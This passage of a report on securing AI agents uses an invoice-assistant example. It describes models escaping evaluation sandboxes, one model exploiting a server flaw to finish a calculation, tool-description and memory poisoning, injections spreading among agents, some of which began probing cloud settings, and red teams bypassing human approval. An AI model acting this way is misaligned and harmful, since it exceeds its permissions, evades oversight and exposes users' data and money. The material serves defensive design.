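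OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training for its newest models while it made these security changes, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. A smaller company faces the same trade-off between security and speed whenever it removes a convenient shared service, because its developers may have to wait for an approved package or build sandboxes with the necessary software already installed. OpenAI also plans to run continuous automated attacks on its own security boundaries, because later changes can reopen a gap.

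### Can any boundary hold a capable model?

After the Trail of Bits experiment, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) that containing an agent with a virtual machine "won't work". The broader objection is that a sandbox is software, software has flaws, and a sufficiently capable agent will find them, so better isolation only delays the escape.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI's system had not fully applied the principles of containment. The package service violated complete mediation and least privilege by making arbitrary outside requests for the agents, and its shared storage let information flow between runs that should have been separate. On this view, the incident shows that containment is hard to build, but not that it can't work.

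The reply is convincing about the package service. If the agents had received only a fixed, read-only set of packages from a service with no internet access, the same flaws would have helped them far less. But the reply is weaker as a general defence of containment, because someone could explain almost any escape afterwards as an incomplete implementation. Containment also depends on a trusted computing base that works correctly, since no policy can compensate for a hypervisor that fails to enforce it. In the last round at Trail of Bits, the agent broke part of that base through previously unknown flaws.

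The disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can make the trusted part small and sound enough. Firecracker's better result gives some support to the view that they can, although one failed attack doesn't show that no attack exists. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard describes a more demanding design called Guillotine, a hypervisor that James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed specifically to contain powerful models. It would have no network connection to the outside, would rely on hardware to enforce its limits, and would include fail-safes comparable to those of a nuclear power plant. Such a design might suit a dangerous experiment, but not an invoice assistant, which has to exchange data with suppliers.

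Imperfect containment can still help defenders notice an attack. Marchand and colleagues found that all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs ended with an unresponsive sandbox, usually because the agent had crashed it early in the attempt. The agent at Trail of Bits also crashed the host several times. A company should treat an unexplained crash as a possible escape attempt and investigate before restarting the agent. This won't catch an attack that succeeds the first time without causing a crash.

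Even a sandbox with a perfect hypervisor would not stop the invoice assistant from making a wrong payment through a gateway it is supposed to use. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, also says that ordinary products link separately isolated agents through email and shared documents, much as the package service linked OpenAI's agents.

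### How strong an agent to plan for

The strongest recent evidence of AI models' hacking ability comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network at the UK AI Security Institute. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research domains, endpoint protection and a dedicated administrator workstation. The designers did not deliberately include an attack path. A model had to gain administrative control of the research domain without being given any login details.

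Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, with the internet off throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, never solved it. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the test.

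The conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, no security team responded to them, and one important Windows protection was disabled. A configuration error also let them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The institute nevertheless regards the results as a minimum, because better supporting software or a larger budget could improve them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real systems, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

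Zero Energy tested movement through a network, not escape from a sandbox. Its main implication for an architect is that the sandbox should run on machines that can reach as little as possible, because even a well-configured internal network may not stop an escaped agent when nobody is watching. The configuration error matters too, since capable agents will find and use such mistakes.

The run times suggest that OpenAI's target of roughly an hour to notify staff and pause an agent could interrupt a similar attack. Short-lived sandboxes could help for the same reason, provided agents can't save their progress for the next run.

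The architect has to plan for how models behave as well as what they are able to do. The models in Anthropic's October 2026 review overstepped on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. In one case that Southern describes, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, and Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server and used it to finish the calculation.

Anthropic has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. It kept the suspension even though its new detection tools blocked every reported case in tests. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that the company also plans to move internal agents to central infrastructure with strong isolation. Both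 steps suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on its own model to respect a weak boundary, even on routine tasks.

A company that uses a commercial model with its safeguards on faces less risk than a laboratory that tests hacking ability with them off. That difference may shrink. The UK institute expects that open-weight models could reach similar ability in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, and anyone who runs one can remove its safeguards. The NCSC already advises organisations to patch flaws within hours and remove unnecessary internet access.

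The evidence supports different levels of isolation for different uses:

| What the agent does | What to plan for | Execution | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls fixed tools only | Mistaken or hijacked tool calls | A restricted process or container | Only the tool gateways |
| Writes and runs code for ordinary work | Hostile code, and a model that works around obstacles | A small virtual machine or gVisor, fresh for each task | Off, or a proxy to named services |
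| Attempts hacking tasks, or runs without safeguards | Unknown flaws, and discoveries that pass between runs | A small, fully patched virtual machine on hosts that hold nothing else of value | Two independent layers, no shared writable services and fast shutdown |

The invoice assistant's spreadsheet scripts belong in the second row. Each attachment can have its own small virtual machine with a read-only copy of that file, no credentials and no network. The script returns typed fields, the host checks them, and the machine is then deleted. The bank credentials stay on a different host, so a script that escaped its virtual machine would still have to break into the payments gateway to move money.

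## How far should an agent trust tools, memory and other agents?

Isolation protects the machine that runs the assistant's code, but it doesn't protect the model from what it reads. Connected tools, saved notes and other agents all add text to the model's context. Companies tend to trust these sources more than a supplier's email, even though some of their text may have come from such an email.

### Five boundaries

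*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on attacks and defences and sorts it by five boundaries. The last column gives examples for the invoice assistant.

| Boundary | What should stay separate | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| User–agent | The user's input and the system's own instructions | A clerk pastes in text that overrides the company's rules |
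| Agent–tool | What a tool does and how the agent decides | The description of a currency converter changes which other tools the assistant calls |
| Agent–execution | A proposed action and its execution | A payment request runs without a check |
| Agent–agent | One agent's contribution and another's decisions | The payer obeys an instruction in the reader's message |
| System–environment | Outside content and the agent's commands or lasting state | A supplier's email becomes a permanent note |

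A failure occurs when something crosses a boundary with more trust, authority, capability or lasting effect than the rules for that boundary allow. Jing and colleagues classify each failure by the first boundary breached and treat any later breaches as the spread of that failure.

This rule helps find the cause of a loss. Suppose the assistant can save its own notes, and a hostile email makes it record that Northgate Paper now adds a 5% surcharge. A month later, the assistant accepts an inflated invoice because of the note. The company loses money when it pays the invoice, but isolation first broke when the email became a note. A stricter payment check would stop this loss, but the note would remain and mislead the assistant in its next task. The later boundaries still matter because each one is another chance to stop the attack.

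The categories overlap, however. The survey discusses hidden instructions in tool outputs under agent–tool and those in emails under system–environment, but a supplier's email reaches the assistant through the mailbox tool, so it fits both. The survey's examples suggest that malicious output from a tool's provider belongs under agent–tool and a poisoned web page under system–environment. The distinction is useful because a company can remove a malicious tool but needs its mailbox.

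The survey covers memory poisoning under three of the five boundaries, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the classification requires judgement. The scheme therefore works better as a checklist than as a way to count failures by type.

### How a tool's description reaches the model

Developers often connect outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP development kits. Suppose the company uses MCP to add another firm's currency converter to the invoice assistant. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes how the harness would load the converter's tools. The harness asks the converter's server for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a free-text description and a description of its inputs. The harness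 copies this text into the prompt unchecked, next to the definitions of the mailbox and payments tools. Any results the converter returns also enter the prompt unchecked.

The protocol does not limit the length or content of a tool's description, so the converter's provider can put any text in front of the model before the model calls a tool. Models choose tools by reading their descriptions, so a description is supposed to influence the agent. A hostile provider can write in the description that a different tool must run first, and the attack can succeed even if the agent never calls the converter.

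Tests of injections in tool results don't cover the risk of poisoned tool descriptions well. *MCPTox* (2025) used tools from more than 45 real servers and reported an average attack success rate of 36.5% for poisoned descriptions. In the same study, injections written for tool results worked far less often when moved into descriptions. An attacker has to write the injection differently for a description because it is one of many in the context, whereas a tool result is the newest text there.

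### A benchmark of poisoned tools

Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models in 11 agent frameworks and in OpenAI's interface without a framework. Each agent had a harmless task, an honest server with file and web tools, and a malicious server with poisoned text. The workspace contained a secret, and a separate server recorded any request that reached the attacker's address.

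The agent took the attacker's action in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs (22.9%). There is proof that the secret reached the attacker in only 255 of those runs. Such proof was impossible in most of the others, because the attack only required reading a file or because the malicious server's test tools recorded the call without forwarding anything.

Failure rates varied widely by model. Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those runs it identified the injection and carried it out anyway. A harness therefore can't treat a warning in the model's output as a refusal.

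The framework usually mattered less. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, although the rate for one model, Llama 4 Maverick, varied by 36.5 percentage points among them. None of the 12 deliberately checked descriptions. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6%, because it rejects duplicate tool names, which blocked attacks that imitated a legitimate tool. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call.

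These attacks were not adaptive. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tested tools that web pages offer to agents, also found uneven progress. Misleading descriptions worked somewhat less often on newer models, but two attacks that only needed a malicious tool to be present still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time.

Four vendors rejected all five of Shaikh and Montaruli's disclosures, so for now the company that connects a tool has to supply the defence.

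### Pinning, vetting and separate credentials

A harmless description can also change after a user approves it. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that an approved server can often gain new capabilities without another review. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The new description made the agent reveal a user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server.

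Pinning a version prevents this kind of switch. The company stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the tool definitions it has reviewed, and the harness rejects any definition that doesn't match. If the server runs on the company's own machines, the company can pin the software too. The operator of a remote server can still change the code without changing the description, and nobody can pin the results because they should differ from call to call. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone reviews the new version.

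The Model Context Protocol's July revision lets harnesses keep a copy of the tool list for a period that the server sets (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). The server can supply a different list after that period, so the revision doesn't provide pinning by itself.

A vetted directory restricts which servers developers can connect. The NSA recommends code audits, an internal registry and an inventory of versions. These measures help keep out abandoned projects and show which systems are affected when someone finds a flaw. But review can miss hostile text. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, an automated scanner rejected only 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly rejected 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Approval also covers only the reviewed version, so a directory works best with pinning.

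Reviewers shouldn't rely on a tool's description of its own behaviour. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires harnesses to distrust a tool's annotations, such as a read-only label, unless they come from a trusted server.

Giving each server its own credentials limits what a compromised server can do directly. For example, a currency converter that has no credential for a user's mailbox can't open it. By contrast, one grant in GitHub's MCP server could give tools access to all of a user's public and private repositories, according to the NSA.

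In the WhatsApp case, though, the malicious server didn't need a credential for the messages because the agent, acting as a confused deputy, used its own access on the attacker's behalf. To prevent this, the company has to keep the outside server's text away from the agent that holds the sensitive access. For a fixed operation such as currency conversion, ordinary software can call the server and pass on a number, so no model has to read the description.

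### How one poisoned memory outlasts its session

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a 2024 attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. A user asked ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contained a prompt injection. The injection made ChatGPT save an entry in Memories, a feature that stores information about the user for later conversations.

ChatGPT then loaded the entry into every new conversation and followed the instruction in it to send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker. The data left through requests for invisible images. The user had opened the hostile page only once, and starting a new chat didn't stop the leak.

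The blog's author told OpenAI in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. After a full demonstration of data theft in June, OpenAI fixed the app in September. The fix stopped attackers from sending data out through images, but untrusted pages could still write to memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the attack partly to the system treating Memories as a trusted record of the user's preferences while letting outside content change them.

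OpenAI later blocked memory in any chat that had already used a connector, which is a link to a service such as Gmail. *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware's account of its own research, reports that a chat could still read a poisoned memory first and then use a connector, and that a shared file could still change memory. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in December 2025.

### Controls on memory

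The split invoice assistant avoids most of this risk because only clerks can save notes. If the company wants the assistant to save its own notes, the harness should record where each one came from, including the task, the user and any email or tool result it was based on. The model shouldn't fill in this record, since an injection could make it record a false source.

If an attacker takes over Northgate's mailbox, the company can then find and delete every note based on Northgate's emails. Deleting only the emails isn't enough. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a memory created from an email remains after the email is deleted. As with flow labels, a summary of ten notes should record the origins of all ten.

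Facts and instructions belong in separate stores. A fact such as "Northgate bills quarterly" can go into typed fields for the vendor and billing period. Only authorised people should be able to edit standing instructions. An attacker could still change Northgate's billing period to monthly so that an extra invoice looks routine.

Expiry limits how long a false entry can do damage. If the assistant handles 40 invoices a day and its notes expire after 30 days, one false note can affect at most 1,200 invoices. A copy of a note should keep the original's expiry date. Otherwise, the assistant could keep a false note past that date by reading it and saving it again. Expiry also removes useful notes, and researchers have done little to measure its benefit.

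The final control is to check authority again whenever the assistant uses a memory entry. A note might record that a clerk approved payments to Northgate of up to £5,000, but the clerk may since have left the company, or the note may be false. The assistant can propose a payment based on the note, but the payments gateway should ignore the note and check current permissions before authorising it.

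In Shaikh and Montaruli's benchmark, memory-poisoning attacks succeeded in 11.5% of valid runs, compared with 27.2% for the main group of poisoned tools. Memory poisoning may still be at least as great a risk, because one successful attack can affect many later sessions.

### Can an injection spread between agents?

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an injection can spread like a computer worm if each agent that reads it passes it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how ideas and goals spread this way. Six coding agents shared a sandbox, took tasks from a common queue and ran for 30 turns each. They could message one another, and each kept a memory file.

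The researchers gave one agent a system prompt that promoted an idea and told the agent to spread it. That agent could only send messages. A language model had improved the prompts over several generations, based on how well each version spread. At the end of a run, another model read the agents' memory files and scored each agent from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if it scored 3, which meant its notes clearly advocated the idea.

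When the first agent could message all the others, a belief in the dominance of AI over people spread among agents that used DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash. It didn't spread among agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In one run, the agents abandoned their coding work and began probing the sandbox's cloud settings. Harmless ideas spread more easily, and a campaign for whale conservation spread among Haiku 4.5 agents too.

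Adoption was low when the first agent could reach only one colleague, because the idea had to pass through two hops. However, the prompts had evolved in the fully connected group, so an attacker who prepared prompts for two hops might do better. A brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. The researchers had already taken over the first agent when the experiment started, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily an outsider could do that.

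Shaikh and Montaruli's benchmark gives a rate for concrete attacks between agents, which succeeded in 16 of 120 valid runs (13.3%). If a compromised agent sends an injection to *k* others, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it compromises *kp* agents on average. Early spread sustains itself when

*kp* > 1

At 13.3%, this requires at least eight recipients. Agents in real groups differ in susceptibility, which can make spread easier. In a worked example with assumed rates, Matsuoka combines two classes of agent, neither of which could sustain an outbreak alone. Infection between the classes raises the equivalent of *kp* to 1.092. Isolation and limits on persistent state reduce it to 0.381.

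*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) lists several experiments in which attacks spread through email assistants, group messages or shared files, and one in which the attack never reached a second hop.

An injection can also gain authority as it spreads. A payment agent that would distrust an instruction in a supplier's email may follow the same instruction when the agent that reads the email passes it on. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that visible messages alone don't show how far an injection has spread. Agents can also communicate through channels nobody planned, as OpenAI's did through a shared package service.

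### What a sub-agent should inherit

A hijacked agent can do only what its permissions allow. Suppose an orchestrating agent creates one agent to read the day's invoices and another to pay them. In the simplest design, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls full delegation, both inherit all of the orchestrator's permissions. If an email hijacks the reading agent, that agent can start a payment itself, so splitting the work adds no protection.

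Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, tested a design in which authority shrinks at each delegation. A grant specifies who holds it, its purpose, the data labels *L* it covers, the permitted operations *O*, the permitted destinations *S* and the number of further delegations *d*. A parent *p* can create a grant for a child *c* only if the child's purpose falls within the parent's and

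*L*_c ⊆ *L*_p, *O*_c ⊆ *O*_p, *S*_c ⊆ *S*_p and *d*_c < *d*_p

A reference monitor checks every action against the agent's grant and checks that every grant further up the chain is still active. So if a clerk cancels the task, a worker that wakes up later can't continue it.

Existing token formats can carry such grants. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes two, Macaroons and Biscuit, whose holders can narrow a token's scope but never widen it. Spending limits need an additional rule, because a parent could otherwise give each of five children its full budget. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires the budgets of concurrent children to add up to no more than the parent has left.

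For the invoice assistant, the two designs compare as follows. The second also restricts messages between agents to typed data.

| | Sub-agents inherit everything | Authority shrinks and messages are typed |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile email hijacks the reader | The reader can pay suppliers and send replies | The reader can only submit false values |
| The reader contacts the payer | The payer may obey instructions in free text | The payer receives fields such as an order number and an amount |
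| A clerk cancels the task | Workers may keep their access | All grants below the cancelled one stop working |
| Five payers share a £20,000 budget | They could spend £100,000 if the limit applies to each agent | They can spend £20,000 in total |
| Main cost | Little work to set up | Someone must define the grants and fields, and a mistake can block legitimate work |

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested their monitor on five office workflows with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They placed injections in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. When every requested action ran, which is close to full inheritance, private data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows. With the monitor, it leaked in 9, and the agents completed all 45 workflows that had no attack.

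All nine leaks went through a public code-review comment, which the task was allowed to post. A monitor that ignores content cannot prevent this, because if it allows an ordinary comment, it must also allow a comment that contains a secret and has the same sender, purpose, labels and destination.

In a related test with scripted agents, a simple list of approved destinations prevented leaks as well as the monitor that enforced shrinking authority. Data leaked in 20% of attacked workflows with either defence and in 73% with neither. The monitor also blocked ten other attacks that the list permitted, in which workers acted after a cancellation or sent the wrong data to an approved destination.

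The protection depends on what the first grant allows. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to it, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. *CAPMAS* (2026), which describes a similar design, notes that tokens don't determine which permissions a request needs, so turning a task into a policy is still difficult.

The agents in this study exchanged free text, so its results don't measure the benefit of typed messages. Jacob and colleagues' earlier tests are better evidence of that benefit. Grants limit what a hijacked agent can do itself, and typed messages limit how much it can influence the next agent.

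The same approach applies to agents outside the company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a compromise can spread from another organisation's agent by a route the receiving company can't see or control. If Northgate's agent submits an invoice, the assistant should trust its message no more than it would trust an email from Northgate. Northgate's agent also can't delegate permission to spend the company's money, because Northgate never had that permission.

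## How do red-team findings change an architecture?

Every limit on an agent's tools, memory and authority relies on assumptions about what an attacker can reach, and some of those assumptions will be wrong. Companies use red teaming (authorised attempts to make a system fail) to find these mistakes before a criminal does. The company's response matters as much as the finding, because the same successful attack can lead to a new phrase in a filter or to a different architecture, and these give very different protection.

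### From a finding to a fix

Suppose a developer gives the invoice assistant a refund tool so that it can return customers' overpayments. The tool has its own bank credentials and takes the account number from the customer's email. A red team then sends an email that makes the assistant refund £1,500 to an account the company has never registered. The company can turn this finding into a design change in six steps:

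1. Reproduce the effect. The team repeats the attack several times on a copy of the system with test money, and notes the model version, harness and settings. It checks the bank's record, because a model can report a refund that never happened.
2. Trace the path. The account number travels from the email to the refund tool and then to the bank.
3. Name the missing or bypassed boundary. The payments gateway checks every payee, but the refund tool never contacts the gateway, so the system lacks complete mediation.
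4. Look for other routes with the same cause. Any other tool with its own bank credentials, such as one for recurring payments, could also bypass the gateway.
5. Choose a fix.
6. Keep the test as a check on an invariant, which is a property that should hold whatever the agent does. "This email can't trigger a refund" is too narrow. "No money reaches an unregistered account" covers every tool and every wording.

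The fourth step is easy to skip under pressure. After agents took over OpenAI's package service, the company blocked the vulnerable paths on 5 and 6 July 2026 and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service.

For the fifth step, the company can choose among four kinds of fix:

| Fix | Applied to the refund attack | What an attacker can still do |
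|---|---|---|
| Patch the instance | Block the account number used in the test | Use another account |
| Lower the probability | Train the model on similar emails or add a filter | Keep trying until an email works |
| Remove the power | Take the refund tool away from the assistant | Nothing through refunds, though clerks must now make them |
| Move the boundary | Give bank credentials only to the gateway, which checks refunds against registered customers | Cause a wrong refund to a registered customer |

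A company can combine these, for example by removing the tool today and moving the boundary next month. Patching is enough when the boundary is already in the right place, such as when the gateway checks refunds but has a bug.

OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. It also advises companies to test plausible bypasses as well as the intended path, and to keep evidence of what the agent attempted and what happened.

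### Eleven real attacks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the third step to eleven published attacks and identifies the principles each one violated. Besides least privilege, complete mediation and secure information flow, the analysis uses two others. Tamper resistance means that attackers can't alter the trusted computing base. The "human weak link" principle requires a design to allow for mistakes by users, administrators and developers.

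| Attack | What happened | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | A message made the assistant find private data and hide it in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, exposed ports | A web page made the coding agent publish its files online | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT SpAIware | A web page planted a lasting instruction in memory | Tamper resistance, information flow |
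| Amp | An injection made the coding agent change its own security settings | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | A file led to hostile code in the user's browser, which stole a login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | A web page made the browser agent copy personal data from a logged-in site | Information flow, human weak link |
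| Devin, secret leaks | A web page made the agent send out stored secrets | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor AgentFlayer | A support ticket made the code editor leak credentials | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code | Text in a code file made the agent leak secrets through name lookups | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | A web page tricked a computer-use agent into running a hostile command | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

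Information flow appears in all 11 cases, least privilege in 6, complete mediation in 3, and tamper resistance and the human weak link in 2 each. Unlike this summary, the paper's written case descriptions include least privilege for SpAIware, and complete mediation and tamper resistance for AgentFlayer, but not the human weak link for Operator. Information flow and least privilege are the most common principles in both.

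The perfect score for information flow is less surprising given that an indirect injection lets untrusted text influence what the agent does, which breaks an integrity rule on information flow. The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog Embrace The Red, whose author, Johann Rehberger, also co-wrote the paper, and most of them steal data. The counts therefore don't show how common each kind of failure is among agents in general.

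The individual cases are more useful to an architect because they suggest specific fixes. For Amp, the paper recommends preventing the agent from changing security settings. For Devin's exposed ports, it suggests a fixed range that only someone outside the sandbox can change. Both fixes take a security decision away from the agent. The proposed fix for AI ClickFix has greater drawbacks. It would stop the agent from copying web content into a terminal without the user's consent, which the paper acknowledges would restrict useful work and leave users with security decisions they may not understand.

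### Claude Code: from commands to destinations

The Claude Code leak shows how a fix can improve as engineers get closer to the cause. In early 2025, Claude Code kept a list of shell commands it ran without the user's approval. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger noticed while using the program that one harmless command needed no approval. He found the list in the program's code and asked Claude which entries an attacker could abuse. Claude identified four network diagnostic tools that could leak data.

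Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and suggested removing the four commands from the allowlist. Anthropic fixed it by 6 June. Removing four commands fixes this flaw but doesn't show that the remaining commands are safe. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), the public record of the flaw, attributes it to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". A command that is safe for the user's files may still contact outside servers, so whoever maintains such a list has to know all the network side effects of every command on it.

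The company's main concern is where its data goes, which a control on outgoing traffic can check directly. In October 2025, Anthropic released a network sandbox for Claude Code that sends all outgoing traffic through a local proxy with a list of approved hosts. This moves the boundary from the command to the destination, so the proxy doesn't need to identify which command opened a connection.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two bugs in the new boundary. In the first, the sandbox interpreted a setting that should have blocked all outgoing traffic as allowing all of it. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025. In the second, the proxy and the operating system interpreted a malformed host name differently, so the proxy approved one destination and the computer connected to another. A fix shipped on 31 March 2026.

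Patching was the right response to both bugs because the boundary was in a sensible place. A simple invariant test that turned on the setting that blocks all traffic and then tried to connect would have caught the first bug. The test has to attempt a real connection, because reading the configuration would only have confirmed that the setting was on. Finding the second bug would have required tests with malformed names.

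An attacker can make an agent put private data into a web address, and the site's owner can then read it in the server's logs. When OpenAI restricted the links its agents could open, it encountered another weakness in lists of approved sites. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere. A strict list also produces such frequent warnings that users learn to click through them.

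OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. An independent crawler records public addresses without access to any user's conversations. The agent can automatically load any address the crawler has recorded. For any other address, the system either directs the agent to a different site or warns the user. An address that an attacker has just created to contain a user's secret should fail this check.

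OpenAI claims only that the check stops an agent from quietly leaking data through the web address itself. The page may still contain false information or a prompt injection. The agent's choice among known addresses could also leak information, as the sequence of links did in the attack on Claude's web-fetching tool.

### Guardrails in the wrong place

A guardrail with an accurate rule can still fail if attackers can go around it. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) found this problem in agents that companies use to attack their own systems. They examined 12 open-source agents with seven language models. In these agents, an orchestrator runs the model's loop and issues tool calls, and a worker, usually a container with hacking tools, carries them out.

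The attacker in this study controlled only the machine that the agent was testing and had no prior knowledge of the agent. The researchers turned on every optional sandbox and guardrail. They then set up that machine so that running hostile code looked like a reasonable step in the agent's task, without using any explicit injected instructions.

| What the attacker achieved | Systems affected |
|---|---|
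| Ran code on the worker | 12 of 12 |
| Used the worker without any effective guardrail | 12 of 12 |
| Stole secrets | 11 of 12 |
| Planted code or settings that survived a reset of the worker | 10 of 12 |
| Reached the operator's machine in some form | 10 of 12 |
| Ran any code there | 8 of 12 |

Three of the systems had no sandbox, so an attacker who ran code on the worker was already on the operator's machine. An attacker could escape the container in seven of the nine systems that used them. Many containers had far more privilege than they needed, and some orchestrators accepted commands from the worker without authentication.

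Seven of the 12 systems had guardrails, all enforced in the orchestrator. One system, RedAmon, uses a text filter and a model to refuse operations against about 150 protected domains, including government and financial sites. But hostile code on the worker can contact these sites directly, without a tool call for the orchestrator to inspect. A better filter wouldn't prevent this, and the operator would see nothing unusual on the screen.

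Pasquini and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing limits in the worker's runtime, where the operating system can refuse a forbidden operation no matter which program requests it. Neither the worker nor the model may change these limits. For network traffic, they recommend a proxy outside the worker. It needs to be outside because all the tested workers had administrator rights inside their environments, so hostile code could interfere with an ordinary program running beside it.

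The researchers see more value in making the worker disposable than in writing detailed rules about which files or commands it may use. The worker would hold no secrets, share no writable folders with the orchestrator, and have a separate network. The few tools that need extra privileges would run in their own containers. For example, the model could request a port scan through a narrow interface but couldn't run arbitrary code in the scanner's container.

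For the same reason, the invoice assistant's spreadsheet scripts run without a network connection, instead of relying on the harness to inspect them.

The proposed architecture follows logically from the attacks, but the study measured existing systems, so it doesn't show how well a finished replacement would resist attacks. The researchers also work for Cracken, which sells its own security-testing platform. Agents that attack hostile machines need unusual privileges, so these failure rates don't apply to office assistants, although the reasons for the failures are more general.

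In the new design, an attacker who controls the worker could still misuse any destination the proxy permits, and poisoned memories could still influence later operations. Pasquini and colleagues know of no automated check that can consistently replace human judgement about what to remember, and suggest sharing as little memory as possible between operations.

### A year of attacks on approval steps

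In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a list of ways in which agents fail, based mainly on interviews and threat models. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revises that list after 12 months of attacks on deployed systems. Three of its seven new categories cover compromised components, abuse of MCP and plugins, and agents that claim authority they don't have. Microsoft also added:

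- Goal hijacking, in which instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent towards a different end.
- Visual attacks on computer-use agents, such as text too small for a person to read.
- Session contamination, in which early information biases later decisions although no single step triggers a control.
- Capability disclosure, in which an agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules.

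The red team bypassed human approval more consistently than it exploited any other weakness. Some attacks relied on the approvers' fatigue. Others persuaded the model not to ask for approval, which worked when the model decided which actions a person needed to see. Attackers also split a harmful result into steps that each looked too minor for review. In several engagements, the whole attack needed no human action after the user started the agent.

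Microsoft's recommendations follow from these methods. Software should use fixed rules to decide when to request approval. The approval screen should describe the underlying tool calls instead of repeating the agent's account of them. The system should split a compound action into its parts before requesting approval, and require stronger approval for actions that are harmful or hard to reverse. It should also watch for unusual patterns of requests.

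A fixed rule about when to ask for approval stops an injection from persuading the model to skip the request, while monitoring approvers for fatigue only makes a mistaken approval less likely. Neither fully prevents an attack split into small steps. Ten false payments of £1,900 would each fall below the invoice assistant's approval threshold, and only its daily limit would stop an eleventh.

Session contamination is also hard to detect because no individual step looks abnormal. Microsoft recommends tracking where context came from, separating trusted context from retrieved content, and limiting how much outside text can enter one session. The red team often combined injection with memory poisoning, as in the SpAIware attack.

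Many of the most damaging attacks were possible because agents disclosed their capabilities, often when testers simply asked. An architect can try to prevent these disclosures, but a stronger response is to make the information less useful to attackers. For example, an attacker who learns that the gateway refuses payments to unregistered accounts still can't pay one. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its mechanism secret.

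Microsoft describes frequencies only in words such as "high" and "very high". The findings are good evidence that these attacks work on deployed systems, but a company can't use them to estimate how often its own approval step would fail.

### Automated attackers

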